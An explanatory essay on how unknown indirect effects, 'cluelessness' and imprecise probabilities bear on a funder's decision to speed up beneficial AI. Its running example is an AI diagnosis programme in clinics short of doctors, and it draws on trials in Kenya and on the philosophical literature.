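# Unknown indirect effects and the decision to speed up beneficial AI

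## What is being decided, and what counts as an indirect effect?

Speeding up a beneficial use of artificial intelligence (AI) means using money, staff or influence to make it arrive sooner, or reach more people, than it otherwise would. People who do this can usually say what good they expect, but far less about what else will follow. Philosophers, economists and regulators disagree about when that ignorance is a reason to hold back. The disagreement is older than AI, since almost every action has some consequences that nobody can trace. New technologies make it harder to ignore because they spread widely and people use them in ways their makers did not anticipate.

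A foundation might have to decide whether to fund an AI diagnosis programme for clinics that have no doctors. Real foundations now face similar choices. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes Horizon1000, a partnership between the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. The tools would help staff with patient intake, triage (deciding who needs care most urgently) and referrals, according to Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026). In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced at least $1 billion for AI over two years. It is hurrying because it believes there is only a short time to influence who benefits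 from AI, and how soon, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026).

Two studies in Kenya provide some evidence about what such tools do. Much of the primary care there, as in many countries short of doctors, is provided by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). For about half the clinicians, a language model read the notes in the background and raised an alert when it detected a likely mistake. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised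 trial in the same network of clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. It is less clear whether their patients fared better, because the estimate ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Others want to do the same on a much larger scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), by a team of computer scientists and policymakers, sets out 18 milestones meant to direct AI research towards the common good. One is a "healthcare aide", which would begin by relieving health workers of paperwork. The team expects that raising the skills and productivity of nurses and physician assistants could then bring care to more patients in regions short of doctors. It proposes prizes of at least $1 million for reaching the milestones, funded by technologists who prospered in the computer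 industry.

Looking back at broadband, mobile phones and social media, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* concludes that people often cannot predict a technology's harmful side effects until it is in wide use, with social networking as the prime example. It also holds that ignoring possible gains can be as big a mistake as ignoring risks. Both claims are plausible, but a foundation that accepted them would still not know whether to fund a given project. The paper recommends randomised trials before wide deployment in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and continued monitoring afterwards. That is sensible, but a trial in a few dozen clinics will not find any harms that appear only once a technology is in wide use.

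### Direct effects, indirect effects and the baseline

A **direct effect** is the result someone acts to produce, which in the clinics is patients with correct diagnoses. An **indirect effect** is any other result of the action, good or bad, intended or not. Policy writers often call these second-order effects. Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* (2025) adds a third order and gives the washing machine and the car as examples of inventions that went on to change society.

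Under this definition, an indirect effect need not be small, remote or harmful. For example, a diagnostic tool that changes how often clinicians prescribe antibiotics may also change how fast resistant bacteria spread among people who never visit the clinic. It could speed up or slow the spread, depending on whether it leads to more prescriptions or fewer.

A better-studied example is the effect on clinicians' own skill. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the tool's initial response was a red alert, its most serious warning, fell from 45% to 35% over the course of their study. This suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out, though they may also have been learning to write notes that did not trigger it. But a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, found a decline in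 doctors' performance without AI at four centres that had introduced it to help spot growths during colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the three months before with the three months after and was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the drop.

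*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. Once the AI was gone, the doctors were not detectably better or worse than at the start, though for the less experienced among them the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction. People had foreseen and discussed AI's indirect effect on doctors' skills for years, and researchers can count the outcome, but they still do not know whether the effect is helpful or harmful. Indirect effects further from the clinic are unlikely to be easier to determine.

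An effect of the programme is a difference from the **baseline**, which is what would happen if the foundation did not act. Clinics can improve without the programme. Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics, introduced a simpler rule-based system before it used any language model. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to treatment guidelines there rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the time. A foundation that compared an AI tool with the clinics as they were before that system would credit the AI with improvements it did not cause. Clinics can also get worse without the programme. Governments have cut billions from global health, and the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, doubts that AI can make up the difference, as Bishop reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). Clinics that go without the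 programme may therefore have fewer staff next year than they have now.

Critics of "AI for good" programmes complain that backers count the immediate effects and overlook who bears the later ones. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025), in *The ‘AI for Good’ Agenda*, argue that the populations such projects claim to serve often suffer AI's social and environmental harms. Africa, for instance, supplies minerals and cheap labour for the industry and takes in much of its electronic waste. They also point to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. The government designed it to improve access to welfare, but on their account it was later used to surveil minorities. These cases show that a well-meant system can do harm its sponsors did not mention. They don't show how often this happens, or how much of the mining or surveillance would have gone ahead anyway, which we would need to know to compare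 the outcomes with a baseline.

In *Challenges to Evaluating Emerging Technologies and the Need for a Justice-Led Approach*, the ethicist Alex John London traces the oversight to how institutions assess new technology. In medical research, a review board looks at one study at a time and asks whether the researchers treat their participants properly. Each study can pass even if the studies together neglect children or pregnant women, because no board is responsible for reviewing them together. A funder makes the same mistake if it evaluates an AI tool only by what the tool does for the patient being treated.

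When new technologies are introduced, some people lose their jobs. London counts this indirect effect as a real harm, but he thinks it unreasonable to call the innovation wrong because of it; the duty to help the displaced workers usually falls to governments. An indirect effect can therefore be considered in a decision without being enough on its own to rule an innovation out.

### Known probabilities, unknown probabilities and unawareness

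In decision theory, a **credence** is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. The **expected value** of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a programme has a 50% chance of saving 200 lives and a 50% chance of saving none, the expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100, although the actual number will be either 200 or 0.

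This arithmetic needs probabilities, and decision-makers are not always in a position to supply them. It helps to keep three states of knowledge apart.

- **Known probabilities.** An urn holds 99 white balls and one red one, and somebody draws a ball without looking. The chance of red is 1%.
- **Unknown probabilities.** The urn holds red and white balls in a proportion that nobody has revealed. Everyone can list the possible results, but the evidence does not fix how likely each one is.
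- **Unawareness.** Somebody reaches into the urn and is stung by a wasp. The wasp was not on the list, so nobody had given it a probability, high or low.

Much of the research on human judgement studies problems like drawing from an urn whose contents are known. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, notes that psychologists often use tasks with urns and cards because these have a correct answer, and that critics doubt whether real uncertainties can be put in such a neat form.

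A diagnosis programme involves all three states at once. Some of its risks have measured frequencies. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with red alerts, and the experts judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. A funder can use these figures to make a rough estimate of the chance of bad advice from that tool in those clinics. The possible long-run effects on clinicians' skill are known, but the studies disagree about them. Nobody can give a current example of unawareness, because naming an outcome makes us aware of it, so examples have to come from the past. London mentions the smartphone, which its users and outside developers turned to purposes that people might not have foreseen before it existed.

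More research can bring unknown probabilities closer to known ones, but unawareness is harder to reduce. A funder can add "something else" to the list of possible effects, and probably should, but then has to judge whether it is more likely to be good or bad with very little evidence.

### The clinic example

The invented case below shows what someone worried about indirect effects would have to establish. None of its numbers are estimates.

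Suppose the programme saves 100 lives in expectation through better diagnosis. (Real estimates of benefit can go wrong too, but take this one as given.) Suppose also that there is some large harm that would cost 10,000 lives, and that funding the programme may change its probability, perhaps because money spent on useful AI also speeds up dangerous AI. Write *p* for the probability of the harm if the foundation does nothing, and *p* + *d* for its probability if the foundation funds the programme. The expected loss from the harm is 10,000 × *p* lives in the baseline and 10,000 × (*p* + *d*) with the programme. Subtract one from the other and *p* drops out:

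net value of the programme = 100 − 10,000 × *d*

The programme is worthwhile, then, only if *d* is below 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

| Change in the probability of the harm (*d*) | Net value, in lives |
|---|---|
| −0.5 percentage points | +150 |
| 0 | +100 |
| +0.5 percentage points | +50 |
| +1 percentage point | 0 |
| +3 percentage points | −200 |

A warning that AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster is a claim about *p*, which drops out. If the chance is 20% with or without the clinics, the warning is no reason to leave them unfunded, though it may be alarming for other reasons. Someone who objects to the programme because of the disaster has to argue that the programme makes it more likely, and say by how much.

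*d* may also be negative. For instance, clinics that diagnose well may notice a new infection early and so make an epidemic less likely. This benefit is limited because a probability cannot fall below zero. If the baseline chance of the harm is only 0.2%, removing it altogether adds only 20 lives to the programme's value, whereas the probability could rise much further from there. This doesn't make an increase more likely than a decrease, but for rare harms, the most that *d* can add to the programme's value is less than the most it can subtract.

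The figure of 1 percentage point is the benefit divided by the size of the harm. If the harm were a million deaths, the programme would break even at a *d* of 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to measure directly. The calculation also treats every life alike, regardless of whose it is. Critics of "AI for good" would want to know whether the 100 and the 10,000 live in the same country, and a funder might reasonably care about that too.

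In this example, "there may be side effects" does not answer the question, because the remark is true whether *d* is 3 percentage points, a hundredth of a point, or minus half a point. The foundation should keep its money in the first case and go ahead in the other two. A useful objection would give some reason to think that *d* is positive and large enough to outweigh the 100 lives. Likewise, a supporter who says that no harm has been found has not shown that *d* is zero.

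Nobody will know *d* exactly, but an expected-value calculation needs only the average of its possible values, weighted by one's credence in each. Suppose a funder has a credence of 90% that the programme leaves the harm's probability unchanged and 10% that it raises it by 15 percentage points. The average is 1.5 points and the net value is minus 50 lives, so the funder should decline, even though the programme is very probably harmless. If the funder instead thinks a rise of 4 points and a fall of 4 points are equally likely, the average is zero, the net value is the full 100 lives, and the programme goes ahead, even though the uncertainty looks far more worrying at first. The decision therefore depends on the credences, and a funder who cannot say what they are has no average to put into the formula.

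## When do unknown effects cancel out?

A funder who cannot put a probability on a distant effect may not need one if the effect is equally likely to do good or harm. If all unknown effects were like this, the 100 lives saved would be reason enough to go ahead with the clinics. Only some are, and philosophers worked out much of what distinguishes them while debating a problem they call cluelessness.

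James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) gave the problem its best-known form. Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller retells Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit in what is now southern Germany raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hitler's family tree has roughly 2^100 places in her generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people appear in it many times. Shiller infers from this that most people of her time who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler among them.

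Sparing a life changes who is born, but so do trivial acts. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and holds up other people by a few seconds, and they hold up others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different sperm reaches the egg. A different child grows up, does different things and affects who is born next. A clinic that starts sending its patients home ten minutes earlier also changes who is born in this way.

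MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out Lenman's argument. The consequences that anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones, so if actual consequences determine what is right, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. Even Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust would be nearly impossible to judge, because it too changed who was born afterwards. Lenman finds this absurd and rejects consequentialism. But a foundation that isn't consequentialist still has a problem because, as Greaves notes, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and a foundation that funds clinics to save lives gives them a lot.

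### Two replies that fail

The effects of an act may fade with time. G. E. Moore cautiously suggested this in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart asserted it seventy years later, comparing remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks the example of helping an old lady across the road is enough to refute them. Helping her can change which children are later conceived. The difference between one child's whole life and another's is usually larger than the value of the help, and the number of changed identities grows with each generation.

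Shiller defends a version of the ripples reply. He supposes that some events happen by pure chance, so an act can only change the probabilities of many possible futures. He then imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss lands against the bias of the coin in use. After a hundred tosses, the last result matches the bias of the first coin a little under 51% of the time. The choice of starting coin greatly affects the first toss but has almost no effect on the last. In the same way, sparing the woman may have affected whether Hitler was born without much changing the chance that some similar dictator would arise.

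This is a good argument about probabilities, but it depends on whether pure chance exists, which is an unsettled question in physics. Shiller accepts that it may not. If it does, there may be no fact about exactly which history would have followed from the other choice. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the standard statement of consequentialism either makes no sense or presupposes something startling about such facts. Greaves avoids this difficulty by assuming that the world is deterministic, and the worry is hardest to answer under that assumption.

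Another reply accepts that the distant effects are large but expects the good ones and the bad ones to cancel out. Greaves answers it with the mathematics of random walks. Suppose that the programme has *n* distant effects, each of which saves or costs one life with equal probability, independently of the rest. Call their total *S*. Squaring *S* gives *n* squares, each equal to 1, plus the products of different effects, which are positive as often as negative and so average zero. The average of *S*² is therefore *n*, and the typical size of *S* is about √*n*. (The exact average of its size, ignoring the sign, is close to 0.8 × √*n* when *n* is large.)

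So the total gets smaller as a share of *n* but larger in number of lives. People who expect the effects to cancel out may be thinking of the share. In a million coin tosses, very close to half come up heads, but the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by hundreds. The table applies this to the clinic example, assuming that the programme is certain to save its 100 lives directly and that its only other effects are the chance ones.

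| Number of chance effects | Average size of their total, in lives | Chance that the programme saves more lives than it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 84% |
| 1 million | 800 | 54% |
| 100 million | 8,000 | 50.4% |

Real effects differ in size and are not independent, and Greaves offers the model only as a simplification. Still, she concludes, as Lenman does, that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences overall than another.

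### The reply that works

The table leaves out the expected value, which is 100 lives in every row. In her successful reply, Greaves gives up the claim that the programme will probably turn out better and instead defends the claim that it has the higher expected value. Applied to a funder, her argument is as follows.

1. Take any distant outcome that the choice might affect by chance, such as a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century who will cost *V* lives.
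2. The choice could matter in two ways. Funding the clinics might lead to the dictator while not funding them would have avoided him, or it might be the other way round.
3. The funder has no more reason to believe the first than the second, and so gives each the same credence, *q*.
4. The contribution to the expected value of funding is then *q* × (−*V*) + *q* × *V* = 0. If the dictator comes to power whatever the funder does, or never does, the choice makes no difference and the contribution is zero again.

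The same steps apply to every other outcome of this kind, however large *V* is or however small *q* is, as long as the two credences are equal. In the formula from the clinic example, chance effects leave the average of *d* at zero, and the programme keeps its net value of 100 lives.

The funder also needs to estimate only how much the programme would change the total value of the future. Estimating the totals with and without it would be hopeless. Fred Feldman objected that expected values require both totals, but Greaves answers that the difference is enough for a comparison, because whatever the totals share drops out, as *p* did from the formula earlier.

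An effect can be real and still make no difference to an action's expected value. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* helps explain this with the butterfly effect from chaos theory. A storm may depend on whether a butterfly flapped its wings, in that it would not have happened otherwise, even though the flap did not make storms any more probable. Expected value depends only on the probability. A funder who learned that the clinics would lead to a dictator should change course, but nobody will ever be able to learn this.

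According to the MIT notes, 100 lives matter no less when millions of others are at stake in ways we can't see, because a human life does not lose value when other lives are also at stake.

### The principle of indifference

Lenman disputes step 3, which relies on the **principle of indifference**. This principle requires equal credences in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects it, as many philosophers of probability do, because it contradicts itself unless it is restricted.

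Greaves illustrates the contradiction with a bookshelf. Somebody is about to take down a book, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, you have no evidence for either, so the principle gives red a probability of one half. If you instead divide them into ten colours, you have no evidence for any of those either, so the principle gives red a probability of one tenth. This is the **problem of multiple partitions**. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, and often no division is more natural than the rest.

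Greaves adds that the problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a nurse takes between one and two hours to cycle 20 kilometres to work. If all times in that range are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the trip takes less than an hour and a half, which means an average speed above 13.3 kilometres per hour. But the same range of times means an average speed between 10 and 20 kilometres per hour, and if all those speeds are equally likely, the chance of a speed above 13.3 is about 67%. Neither time nor speed is obviously the right quantity to use.

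Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false, but not that all reasoning of this kind is mistaken. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a credence of one half. Doctors and statisticians depend on similar reasoning. Working out from a test how likely a patient is to be ill requires a starting probability, and medical trials normally begin with one that favours no hypothesis over its rivals. Someone who never accepted such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. So some restricted version of the principle must be true, though Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state it.

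She thinks it clearly applies to chance effects, because every story has a precise counterpart. If helping the old lady could lead to a dictator through some chain of delays and meetings, then not helping her could do so through an equally plausible chain. This seems right, and it also explains why the bookshelf example is a weaker objection than it looks. There are many ways to list the colours of books, but only one way to swap "fund" and "don't fund" in a story about what follows.

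Mason had earlier defended the principle on different grounds. She argues that it has no independent justification, but that all practical reasoning depends on it, just as it depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Her defence is weaker than Greaves's because it leaves open which unknown effects the principle covers. But it does show that Lenman's objection, if it worked, would undermine far more than consequentialism.

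Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, accepts the conclusion but thinks Greaves asks too much by requiring exactly equal credences. He points out that helping the old lady makes it more likely that in five years you will have befriended her or fallen in love with her son. He proposes a looser test, which requires only that we have no reason to think one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's. Greaves could reply that the friendship is foreseeable in her sense, because she counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect remains unlikely.

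Friederich's looser test is more practical but needs care, because small biases add up. If each of the million one-life effects in the earlier example has a 50.1% probability of being harmful and a 49.9% probability of being helpful, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000 lives, twenty times the direct benefit. The total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to *n*, while the net effect of chance grows only with the square root of *n*. A funder can still average over both possible directions of the bias and get zero, unless they have a reason to expect one direction in particular.

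### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the problem that indifference solves **simple cluelessness**. She contrasts it with **complex cluelessness**, which arises when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of acting would tend to be much better than those of not acting.
2. There are also some reasons to think that they would tend to be much worse.
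3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five, and they have fairly solid evidence for this. But many of those children will grow up to have children of their own, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. The net effect on population size may matter more than the lives the evaluators count, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

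Greaves takes another worry from Emily Clough. When outsiders pay for health services in a poor country, its government may have less incentive to provide good ones, and its citizens may be less inclined to demand them. An AI diagnosis programme could do harm in this way, but it could also show people what decent care is like and make them less willing to accept anything worse.

Assigning 50% to each side doesn't resolve these cases. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few rest on different evidence and may differ greatly in strength. Someone who knows that one horse is faster and the other has the better jockey has a reason to favor each, but no reason to think their chances are equal. Greaves thinks that no plausible principle requires equal credences merely because the arguments are inconclusive. She then explores whether imprecise probabilities, a set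 of probability assignments in place of a single one, would describe this state of mind better.

She is less sure how much complex cluelessness should trouble us. The same three conditions hold when people choose a degree, take a job or decide whether to give up caffeine, and most people make these choices without much distress. Perhaps charitable donors worry too much, or perhaps their worry comes from something the three conditions leave out. Her comparison with ordinary life is a useful caution for funders who treat every unresolved argument as a reason to do nothing. But it doesn't show that the arguments are unimportant, because people can make a choice calmly and still be mistaken.

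*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim 2019) argues that the two kinds of cluelessness are not distinct, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. We can certainly find some reason on each side of almost any choice. Helping a stranger across the road might inspire onlookers to be kind, or might teach the stranger to rely on help that won't always be there. But Greaves's conditions concern reasons to expect *substantially* better or worse effects, and these reasons are weak. The boundary is probably a matter of degree, so some cases are hard to classify, but others are still clear.

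### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich proposes telling the two kinds apart in practice with a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is **insensitive** if it would survive a wide range of changes in circumstances, and **sensitive** if even small changes would break it. Flipping a switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and histories. Suppose, however, that two people meet because an old lady crossed the road at a particular moment, and they later have a son called Max. The link between her crossing and Max's birth is sensitive, because almost any other change to the traffic that day would have prevented his birth.

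Friederich proposes that simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes and complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones. We have a reason to think an act will tend to have good or bad effects only if we have at least a rough idea of how it would produce them, and the mechanism works in more than one precise set of circumstances. For example, a couple wondering whether children would make them happier can see from other couples that children often bring a sense of purpose and money worries. Both effects are fairly predictable, but the couple may still have no idea which will matter more.

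The match is not perfect, and Friederich himself gives an exception. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road, with no signpost or other clue to which way the harbour lies. In almost any weather or traffic, her choice of road will determine whether she catches the boat, so the cause is insensitive. But her cluelessness is simple, because she has no reason to prefer either road.

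Effects cancel in expectation when there is no reason to expect them to favour one option. Alice's case suggests that cancelling depends on this condition rather than on sensitivity itself. Sensitive effects nearly always meet the condition because nobody can trace them. Friederich also argues that it would be arbitrary to hold people responsible for sensitive effects, as countless other acts were just as necessary for Max to exist. That may be true, but a funder who works with expected values does not need this argument, since these effects already contribute zero.

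### Sorting the effects of the clinics

A funder can sort the indirect effects of the diagnosis programme by taking each story about harm, swapping "fund" and "don't fund", and asking whether the new story is just as plausible.

Stories about timing pass this test. The programme will change when patients leave the clinic, whom they meet on the way home and which children they conceive. One of those children may become a tyrant, but so may one of the children who would have been born without the programme. The funder can ignore these effects, along with the possibility that a patient saved by the tool will become a murderer, unless there is reason to think such patients are more dangerous than other people. The effect on population size is different, because saving lives predictably makes the population larger, and this raises the same questions as the bednets.

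Antibiotic resistance at first resembles Alice's fork, because a funder who knows nothing about how the tool affects prescribing has no reason to expect more resistance rather than less. But the effect is insensitive, since a tool that recommends antibiotics too readily will do so in clinic after clinic. A funder can therefore learn the direction of the effect by counting prescriptions in the first few clinics. Treating the effect as zero would be a mistake when this evidence is so easy to get.

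The effect on investment in AI fails the test. If the clinics do well and the results make the news, investors could put more money into AI companies. Some of that money would pay for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. If we swap the options, the story is that investors put more money into AI because a foundation declined to fund the clinics, which is not as plausible. There are opposing arguments, for instance that successful clinics would draw engineers and money away from frontier AI and into modest medical tools. But that argument depends on separate evidence and may be much weaker or much stronger than the first.

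Suppose a funder in the clinic example has 30% credence that the programme attracts investment and so raises the probability of the large harm by 3 percentage points, 20% that it diverts engineers and so lowers the probability by 1 point, and 50% that it changes nothing. The average of *d* is 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 points, and the programme's net value is 30 lives. If the funder instead has 50% credence in the increase and 30% in no change, the average is 1.3 points and the net value is minus 30 lives. If the evidence does not favour either set of credences over the other, the funder cannot say whether the programme saves lives in expectation.

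## How should one choose when there are serious reasons on both sides?

Suppose a funder has read every argument about the clinics and can conclude only that *d*, the programme's effect on the probability of the large harm, lies between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3. The net number of lives saved is 100 − 10,000 × *d*, so the programme could do anything from saving 300 lives to losing 200. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases of complex cluelessness, and what the funder should do depends on which rule is right.

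### Acting on a best guess

The simplest rule is to settle on one set of credences anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. If the funder treats every value of *d* in the range as equally likely, the average is 0.5 points, the net value is 50 lives, and the programme goes ahead.

This rule always produces an answer, and following it prevents a mistake that *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates with a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga. You know that somebody is about to offer you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. If the probability of rain is *r*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*r* dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25*r* − 10. These always add up to 5, so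 at least one of them is positive, and someone with a single probability never turns down both. Someone who thinks only that *r* is between 10% and 80% might see no clear reason to take either bet, and so miss a guaranteed $5.

The funder's two sets of credences about AI investment showed the trouble with best guesses, but a much smaller difference in credences can change the decision. Suppose the funder thinks only the two ends of the range are possible, a rise of 3 points and a fall of 2. With a credence of 59% in the rise and 41% in the fall, the average of *d* is 0.95 points and the programme saves 5 lives in expectation. With 61% and 39%, the average is 1.05 points and the programme loses 5 lives in expectation. It is hard to see how anything we know about AI investment could support 59% rather than 61%.

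Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has pressed this charge of arbitrariness furthest. He considers a comparison arbitrary if, on balance, we have no more justification for it than for a different verdict. We need some reason to favour it, though not a formal proof. One participant in the discussion of *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* complained that DiGiovanni repeatedly signals an argument against precise credences but never gives one.

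The charge is strongest near the break-even point. If every sensible set of credences put the programme's value well above zero, a rough guess would be good enough. This suggests that the funder should look at all the sensible credences before deciding whether a guess is needed.

### Keeping the whole range

The funder could instead use the **imprecise probabilities** that Greaves explored, keeping every probability assignment on which *d* averages between −2 and +3 points.

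A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, which Mogensen discusses, offers some evidence that people already reason this way. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if you expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if you expect more. These people seem to avoid bets whose chances they do not know. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, but it is not obviously foolish.

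With a set of assignments, the funder no longer has one expected value to maximise and needs another rule. Under **maximality**, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Funding the clinics is better on the assignments where *d* averages less than 1 point, and not funding them is better where *d* averages more. Neither option is better on every assignment, so both are permissible.

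Mogensen's 2021 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly* applies this to a choice many people find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. For less than that, the Against Malaria Foundation can hand out enough bednets to save a young child's life, according to the 2018 estimates he cites. But as Greaves pointed out, the nets may also change the size of the population, and studies conflict on whether parents reduce the number of children they have by enough to offset the lives saved. A larger population might strain the environment, or it might produce more inventions. Either could slightly alter the risk of human extinction.

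The stakes there are enormous if future people count equally. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change a hundred million times smaller would matter as much as one child's life. Mogensen thinks nobody can rule out that the nets raise the risk by that much relative to the wishes. Some reasonable probability assignment will therefore favour the wishes, so a donor who cares only about doing the most good does not have to prefer the nets, though they do not have to prefer the wishes either.

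He admits that he cannot prove our credences should be so spread out and that he relies largely on intuition. Philosophers have no accepted account of how wide a set of probabilities should be, given the evidence. This is a serious gap because, under maximality, the width determines which options are permissible. If the top of the funder's range for *d* were 0.9 points, the programme would save at least 10 lives on every assignment and the funder would have to go ahead. At 1.1 points, both options would be permissible. So the arbitrariness that troubled us about best guesses also affects where we set the edges of the range.

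*A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to support a pause in AI development. The agent's probability that the pause would lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If the pause would do as much good if it lowered the risk as harm if it didn't, maximality permits the agent either to support or to oppose it, although three quarters of the range favours the pause. If the range started at 0.51, maximality would forbid opposing it.

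### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni argues that our ranges should usually be very wide because of unawareness. According to the summary in PhilEvents' *CFP*, he holds that our evidence is too coarse for us to compare actions by their long-run consequences. On this view, any estimate, calculated or informal, should be severely indeterminate. Someone who wants to do the most good for everyone would then have no justified view about which action does more good.

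The argument also covers outcomes we can name but not describe in detail. For example, the funder lists "frontier AI arrives sooner" as one outcome, but it includes a huge number of possible futures, some much better than others.

DiGiovanni claims that we have positive grounds for thinking that the unlisted outcomes include weighty reasons both for and against the clinics, and that these grounds do not settle which side is stronger. The argument would be weak if it relied only on the possibility that those outcomes contain reasons against the clinics. They might equally contain reasons in favour, and a funder who knew nothing more could treat them like the chance effects that cancel in expectation.

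In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) connect this with imprecise probabilities. They argue that there is no principled way to choose a probability for "something else" on a list of possible effects, and infer that the set of probability assignments should be large. In the clinic example, suppose the known arguments put *d* between 0 and 0.8 points, so that the programme saves at least 20 lives on every assignment. If "something else" could add or subtract another 0.3 points, the top of the range rises to 1.1 points. The programme then leads to a net loss of 10 lives on some assignments, and maximality no longer requires the funder to go ahead.

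Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are more confident. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce the risks of AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that this confidence is unjustified, given how little we know about the far future and our influence on it. Neither side derives its view from a worked-out theory of how evidence limits the set, so the disagreement rests on judgement.

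One objection is that unawareness also affects ordinary predictions. People who forecast elections and wars cannot list everything that might happen, yet the best of them have good records. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, but thinks it is large enough to matter. The comparison helps a funder with effects that show up within a few years, such as changes in prescribing, but much less with effects on the far future, where no forecaster has a record.

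### Attempts to narrow the choice

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to find the most effective ways of helping others, published critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, collected in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. They awarded prizes to three essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Since DiGiovanni and one of his collaborators were two of the three judges, that outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

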